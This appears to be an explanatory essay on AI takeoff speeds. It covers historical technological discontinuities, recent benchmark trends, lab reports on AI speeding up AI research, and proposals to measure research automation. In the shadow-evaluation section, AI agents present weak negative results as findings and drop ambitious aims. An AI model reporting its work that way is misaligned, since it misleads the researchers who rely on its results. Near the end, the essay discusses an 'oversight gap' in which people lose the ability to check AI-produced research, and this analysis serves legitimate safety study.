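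Engelbart's feedback loop was weak, however, because his tools improved only some of his researchers' work. Yudkowsky thought a computer mouse was a poor comparison for a larger prefrontal cortex. The case shows that insight and some feedback are not enough, but it is weak evidence about a loop in which the tools do all the research.

Hanson explained the gap between people and chimpanzees partly by how innovations spread. Chimpanzees could not acquire a useful change in the human brain, so humans kept the whole advantage, but human inventions spread to competitors through imitation and trade. Yudkowsky replied that innovations spreading between AI systems would not help people, who cannot install a better algorithm in their own brains. This part of the dispute is about who would benefit from a jump in AI capability. Progress would be just as discontinuous if every laboratory made the jump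 at the same time.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the historical evidence. Hanson read Yudkowsky as predicting that the arrival of human culture had raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but Hanson estimated that the three accelerations were similar in size. Yudkowsky said he had not meant to derive such a prediction, and he doubted that population growth measures capability. For example, a wolf that hunts better may also need more food, so the same land might support fewer wolves. This objection weakens Hanson's test, but it also leaves Yudkowsky's theory without a test.

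Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that progress would be gradual because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody would therefore build a slightly worse version of human-level AI first. That version would already transform the world, so the world would be changing very quickly before human-level AI arrived.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with a fast one. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output to double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, though he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Growth towards a singularity can meet this definition of slow. If output follows the hyperbola 1/(10 − t), with t in years, it doubles between years 2 and 6, and its first one-year doubling runs from year 8 to year 9. An economy that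 went from today's growth rate to doubling every month within a single year would not meet the definition, even if its growth later settled into an ordinary exponential.

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology. Easy improvements in that skill may not have evolved until our ancestors began to benefit from culture, and then they evolved quickly. AI developers are always looking for useful abilities, so they should miss fewer easy improvements.

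*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* explores this with a thought experiment in which breeders select monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until they succeed. Christiano would expect the monkeys to improve much more smoothly than our ancestors did, while the post leans slightly towards expecting a pattern similar to our ancestors'. In another version, the question is whether 100,000 years of moderate selection would make chimpanzees much better at passing on culture. If it would, evolution had neglected easy improvements, as Christiano supposes.

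Nobody can run either experiment, and the original jump happened only once, for uncertain reasons. *New report*, which announced Yudkowsky's 2013 analysis of the intelligence explosion, includes an outline that lists the question of how much of the jump came from greater individual intelligence and how much from a one-time change in the human line. If it came mostly from the ability to accumulate knowledge, AI may be unable to repeat it, because language models already learn from what people have written down.

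### Large jumps in the history of technology

Christiano's argument rests partly on the belief that technological progress rarely jumps. AI Impacts tested this on 38 trends in 21 areas. Its researchers collected suggestions for inventions that might have caused a jump, chose measures for which they could find data, and compared each new record with an extrapolation of the earlier ones. They found jumps of at least ten years' progress in 20 of the trends, but many of those trends were too noisy or sparse for a jump to be surprising. Only ten events produced a large and robust jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of them.

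| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | more than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | about 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | about 230 |
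| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

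Several of these jumps happened when steady progress passed a threshold. The first aeroplane, in 1903, was about as fast as an ocean liner, but it could not cross an ocean. Aircraft then improved for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic speed record. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, they beat the fastest liner by a factor of four. Anyone who had plotted the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted the jump.

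AI research might have thresholds of this kind. If a laboratory can let AI systems run experiments unsupervised only once they are reliable enough, several years of gradual improvement could speed up research almost all at once. Direct measurements of the systems would show the improvement before research output did.

Other jumps were large because few people had been trying to improve the measure. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The German army apparently built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and gave up accuracy and destructive power for range. Measures of a single product feature, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. This suggests that general ability in AI, which many companies are working hard to improve,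 should progress more smoothly than a narrow skill that nobody has tried to train.

Nuclear weapons are the best historical case for Yudkowsky's view. Explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years, and then a new source of energy made them more than two thousand times as powerful for their weight. The jump combined recently discovered physics, a threshold in the amount of material needed and the enormous spending of the Manhattan Project. A similar discovery could still be made in AI, but most important scientific discoveries did not produce such jumps. Grace and her colleagues, for example, found no jump from penicillin in any measure of syphilis or its treatment.

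The size of a jump also depends on which curve researchers extrapolate. The size of British warships had been growing roughly along a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend, instead of about 400. The singularity in ship size never happened, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

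Jumps often accompanied a lasting change in the speed of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.4 before. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI progress would suggest that faster progress will follow.

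### What base rate the history supports

The study found large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of one each year, or about 1% per decade. Such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress. Of these base rates, the last is the most useful for judging whether AI will reach a particular level, such as the ability to do all AI research, in a single leap.

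All these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps. It treats its results as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* avoids much of this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. The post identifies 12 that seem to have had a big discontinuity, and guesses that a closer study would confirm about a third of them as large and robust, or 8% of the sample.

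A comment on the post allows a rough check of that guess. According to the comment, AI Impacts had already studied seven of the 12 technologies that the post listed as plausible big discontinuities, and had confirmed three. Applying the same proportion to all 12 gives about 5 out of 50, or 10%. The commenter adds that a category as broad as robotics contains many technologies, so the rate for a single one should be lower. A rate of about 10% over a technology's lifetime is better supported than 32%, although one person made the original judgements, mostly from Wikipedia articles, and AI Impacts had studied only seven cases.

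The post raises the estimate for AI to 30%, partly because GPT-3, a language model from 2020, may have been a discontinuity. Several readers disagreed. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable values, ten times as many as the largest earlier language model, but its accuracy at predicting text seemed to follow a known relationship between size and performance. One reader argued that any jump would therefore have been in spending. He calculated that even a secret project costing a trillion dollars, ten thousand times as much as the projects of the day, would have been just under four years ahead of the trend.

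AI Impacts looked at two AI trends and found no jump in either equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Chess programs improved steadily between 1984 and 2018, with one notable result four years ahead of the trend. The other trend was the error rate in an image-recognition contest, which AlexNet, a neural network, won in 2012. Many researchers date the modern era of AI from that victory. The test was weak because the contest had only two earlier years of results, but it does show that an invention can redirect a field without a large jump in the field's main measure.

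### AI benchmarks since 2023

The most striking recent rise was on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the best AI system scored 0.50%. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, using its standard test set-up.

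This looks like two jumps in a row, but they can't be expressed in years of earlier progress because the test was new and had no earlier trend. Whether progress accelerated also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the score rose by about 30 in four months and then by 33 in six weeks, which suggests a sharp acceleration. If the score is treated as a chance of success, the odds rose from 1 to 199 to about 1 to 2.3, an 86-fold gain, and then by a further factor of 3.9. That is roughly a tripling every month in both periods, with no acceleration. Three results are too few to show which description is better, but steady improvement in the odds can raise a percentage score from almost nothing to most of the available marks within half a year.

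The test set-up also had a large effect. On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that managed its working memory using features designed by OpenAI. The 37-point difference between the two set-ups was larger than either gain between models.

A composite of many tests is less sensitive to such effects. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A September 2026 update from Epoch AI gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Growth on the index therefore sped up and then stayed close to the faster rate.

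Ten years is too coarse a threshold for a measure that moves this fast, and counting in months makes more sense for AI. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At the old rate of about 8 points a year, a single jump between those scores would have counted as only five years of progress, too little for even a moderate discontinuity.

In the summer of 2026, for example, the best score rose from 162.5 on 9 June to 167 on 3 September, a gain of 4.5 points in 86 days. The trend of 14 to 15 points a year would have added 3.3 to 3.5 points in that time. The extra point or so put GPT-6 Astra three to five weeks ahead of the trend. Most of that lead may be estimation error, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results arrive. The score of an earlier model, o1, moved from 142.3 to 142.7 between two editions. If the June score was 0.4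 points too low and the September score 0.4 points too high, those errors would account for most of the extra gain.

The same model that doubled the best score on one new test was close to the existing trend across many tests. A composite index can hide a jump in a single ability, possibly an important one. But Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees concerns a jump in general intelligence, and the index shows no such jump, even though laboratories have repeatedly made models many times larger and a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The record up to September 2026 fits Hanson's and Christiano's expectation that weaker versions come first. It does not show what would happen once AI systems could do AI research without people.

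Progress may be less even in particular fields. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that performance on its cybersecurity tasks had risen above the earlier trend. A few results above a trend could mean a jump, a faster trend or an unusually strong group of models, and only later results can show which explanation is right.

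METR's time horizons measure progress in task length, a more intuitive unit. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates by others put the doubling time at about four months. As with Epoch AI's index, the growth rate rose, but the individual steps were modest. The horizon went from 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is 1.75 doublings in six months, when a doubling time of 89 days would give two. METR later corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to a fifth. If the GPT-5 figure was too high by the full amount, the gain was about two doublings.

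This record became much less useful in the spring of 2026. METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The test could not have distinguished a horizon of 20 hours, which would have been ordinary progress, from one of 2,000 hours, which would have been more than seven doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.6, or nearly two years of progress at the recent rate. To detect such a jump, METR would need longer tasks and would have to find out how long skilled people take to complete them.

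## How far AI already speeds up AI research

Test scores show what AI systems can do, but not how much faster the laboratories that build them are working. Reports on that subject often confuse four quantities:

- the share of a laboratory's code that AI writes;
- the share of its research tasks that AI leads, with people supervising;
- how much faster one particular task goes with AI;
- how much faster AI makes overall progress.

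Suppose a research project takes 100 working days. Researchers spend 80 of them writing code and running experiments, and the other 20 choosing the question, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, they take 8 days and the whole project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could be at most five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Thorstad's bottleneck argument relies on it.

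In this example, AI might write all the code while people lead every task. It might also save no time, if checking the code took people as long as writing it themselves.

### What Anthropic reports

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. As Claude produced more code, human code review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get.

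In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The figures are self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic gave a more modest estimate of AI's effect on its overall progress in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks quoted in Kwa (2026). It put the effect "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its pace of progress, and located the gains in engineering more than in research judgement. Anthropic has not published its method. The estimate is also four months older than the 26% figure, so it doesn't rule out a doubling by August. But the two are compatible. If Claude had taken over 26% of the work completely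 and nothing else had changed, the remaining work would have taken 74% as long as the whole did before, making progress only 1.35 times faster.

Thomas Kwa works at METR, but his analysis is his own and some of his colleagues disagree with it. He tried to work out how much research Anthropic's extra code represents. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that

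research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

With eight times the code and no more of the other work, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Amdahl's law would allow at most a twofold gain from speeding up half the work. Kwa's formula allows more because extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. He uses it because, if every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the amount of code could at most have doubled. Since it rose eightfold, either researchers have found ways to use code in place of other work, or much of the new code is worth little.

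A METR trial in early 2025 supports the second possibility. Developers wrote more lines of code when they could use AI, perhaps 1.8 times as many. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code has risen only about 4.4-fold. Kwa's estimate of the gain per researcher then falls to between 1.8-fold and 2.1-fold, after also allowing for AI helping less with the most important code. People also use AI to write programs they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own, make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

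Research also needs chips, so overall progress speeds up by less than the researchers do. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which

speed-up of progress = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With computing power fixed, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive make progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the 100-day project example, the 3.6-fold gain only doubles the speed of progress. A tenfold gain on most of the work might therefore only just meet the standard that Anthropic said in April it was far from meeting. The exponents are one person's estimates, but any formula in which progress also depends on computing power will shrink the gain.

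Anthropic has also surveyed its staff, and in March 2026 the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI. Surveys like this are weak evidence because people judge their own speed badly. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though much of that gap may have come from inexperience with the tools. METR (2026) also reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found the conclusion inadequately supported. Its reviewers thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. They added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

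### OpenAI's account

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

According to its figures, by mid-August the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. Together, coding agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

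These figures measure activity. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery in the same time. Li and colleagues point out that the figures are not estimates of effective research labour or of the returns ratio.

OpenAI's data on results are more informative but harder to interpret. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown substantially. Kwa estimates that a threefold annual rise in computing power would alone multiply research inputs by about 1.6 a year. A laboratory could therefore progress faster and run more experiments even if its AI tools contributed nothing.

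Between January and July, agents also became more successful at the tasks researchers gave them. An AI system graded the tasks, and OpenAI excluded those with unclear outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the parts of research that are hard to automate will take up more of people's time.

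An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are one of those limits. On 7 August the company restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently already had other uses for it. One week at one company can't show how much more they would have discovered with more chips.

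### Agents on open-ended research

Most tests of AI research ability give an agent a fixed metric to improve, such as how quickly it can train a small language model. Agents have beaten human experts at several such tasks. But a researcher also has to decide which question is worth asking, what evidence would answer it and when to give up on an approach. Some developers have tried to test this by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. Acceptance is a noisy measure, because a second committee would reject about half the papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

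*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a third kind of test, called a shadow evaluation. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so it could not look up the answers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of AI credits, further credits for running experiments, and access to the web. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers.

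The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers received clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers, then dismissed these ideas based on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times and never received an acceptance, but mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with hours left and less than half the budget for AI use spent.

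This suggests that humans still do most of the work assigned to them in the 100-day example. Anthropic's remark about engineering and judgement and the small share of planning in OpenAI's data also suggest this. The finding is compatible with OpenAI's claim about its research intern, which covers well-defined tasks under human direction.

The study is limited because it covers only two questions, and because the graders had already answered those questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that model's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that a fault in the original set-up caused them. But both laboratories have since released stronger models, and agents whose ideas resemble those of experts may not need much better judgement before some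 of their papers succeed.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI could double the speed of research without setting off an intelligence explosion. Progress would keep accelerating only if the feedback were strong enough to put the growth exponent above 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors estimate whether AI has reached that point, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Progress then speeds up even if the number of researchers and the computing power for training stay fixed.

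Cunningham and his co-authors calculate that, for the feedback to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reported gains among AI engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, AI progress is speeding up AI research, but not enough to meet that condition.

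The calculation is rough and could be too high or too low. The 9% may be too high because it is based on engineers' gains, and AI seems to help more with engineering than with the rest of research. But the effect per point has been growing, so an average over the whole period would understate its present strength. The nine economists and AI researchers therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also warn that it might be narrow, with AI getting ever better at improving its own algorithms while its usefulness for other work rises much more slowly. They add that it might be brief if a shortage of chips, data or human judgement later weakened the feedback.

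Ramez Naam is more pessimistic about the same evidence, estimating that feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to reach the threshold, compared with about 1.7 times in Cunningham's calculation. Naam also judged that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat in 2026, although OpenAI reports rising success on the tasks its researchers delegate. He and Cunningham's group agree that feedback was below the threshold in September 2026, but the size of the gap matters for forecasts. If AI's usefulness to researchers keeps rising, a gap of less than twofold could close within a few model releases, while a tenfold gap might require agents to acquire the judgement they lacked in the shadow evaluations.

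### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers disagree too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profit organisations.

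Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mainly because it would speed up all the others. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about computing power and less often about data. Fifteen people distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected the ideas to be harder for AI. The shadow evaluations a year later fit that expectation, although the agents struggled more with judging and developing ideas than with producing them. Two interviewees had predicted that generating ideas would be easy and telling good ones from bad would be hard.

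The clearest division was between researchers at companies and those at universities. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automating their own work through steady improvement. Academics' views varied more, and several thought that major obstacles remained. Company researchers attributed their confidence to what they had seen, including several years in which sceptics' predictions failed. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI, and one said that talking about an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

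Agreement within either group is weak evidence by itself. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which benefit when investors share that belief, while universities reward criticism. Company researchers have better access to the newest systems, so their view deserves some extra weight on what those systems can do now, but less on whether progress will keep accelerating.

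The sample was also not random, so 20 out of 25 is not an estimate of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, recruited some because they had written about the subject, and found ten through personal networks and recommendations. The interviews took place before most of the growth in agent use that Anthropic and OpenAI describe.

Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their best research systems for internal use. Outsiders would then depend even more on what the companies choose to publish. The interviewees were split over "red lines" (fixed limits that would trigger a strong response), but almost all favoured more transparency.

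### What laboratories should measure

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures that companies and outside groups could track. They argue that benchmarks alone are not enough, because most test software engineering and none shows whether people can still check the work. The table lists five of the measures and a weakness of each.

| What it would help to show | Measure | Weakness |
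|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could do the research | Scores on research tasks for AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Test tasks have clearer goals than real projects |
| How AI changes researchers' work | Automatic records of how researchers spend their time | Staff may object to the loss of privacy |
| Whether machines are replacing labour | Computing as a share of research spending | The share can rise for other reasons, such as larger experiments |
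| Whether progress is faster | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | Extra staff and chips also produce such gains |
| Whether people catch AI's mistakes | Defects in AI-produced code and analyses, by level of human review | Somebody has to find the defects |

Each measure is ambiguous, but combinations can be more informative. For example, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work rise, people are probably losing control of the quality of the research. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much checking a laboratory needs and how much it achieves. AI could widen this gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by helping them review. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence.

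The companies have not yet published any figure that isolates AI's contribution to overall progress. Cunningham and his co-authors think it would be most useful to know how fast software efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how the laboratories divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With these figures, outsiders could estimate the feedback directly instead of relying on engineers' reports.

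According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level of its published measures at which it would limit automation. Anthropic does have a threshold for overall progress, which it would cross if AI doubled the pace. Kwa calculates that this would not happen until Anthropic's researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, which would require AI to automate more than 90% of their coding. If computing power also rose eightfold over the same two years, he estimates that progress would be about five times as fast by the time AI's contribution alone had doubled the pace.
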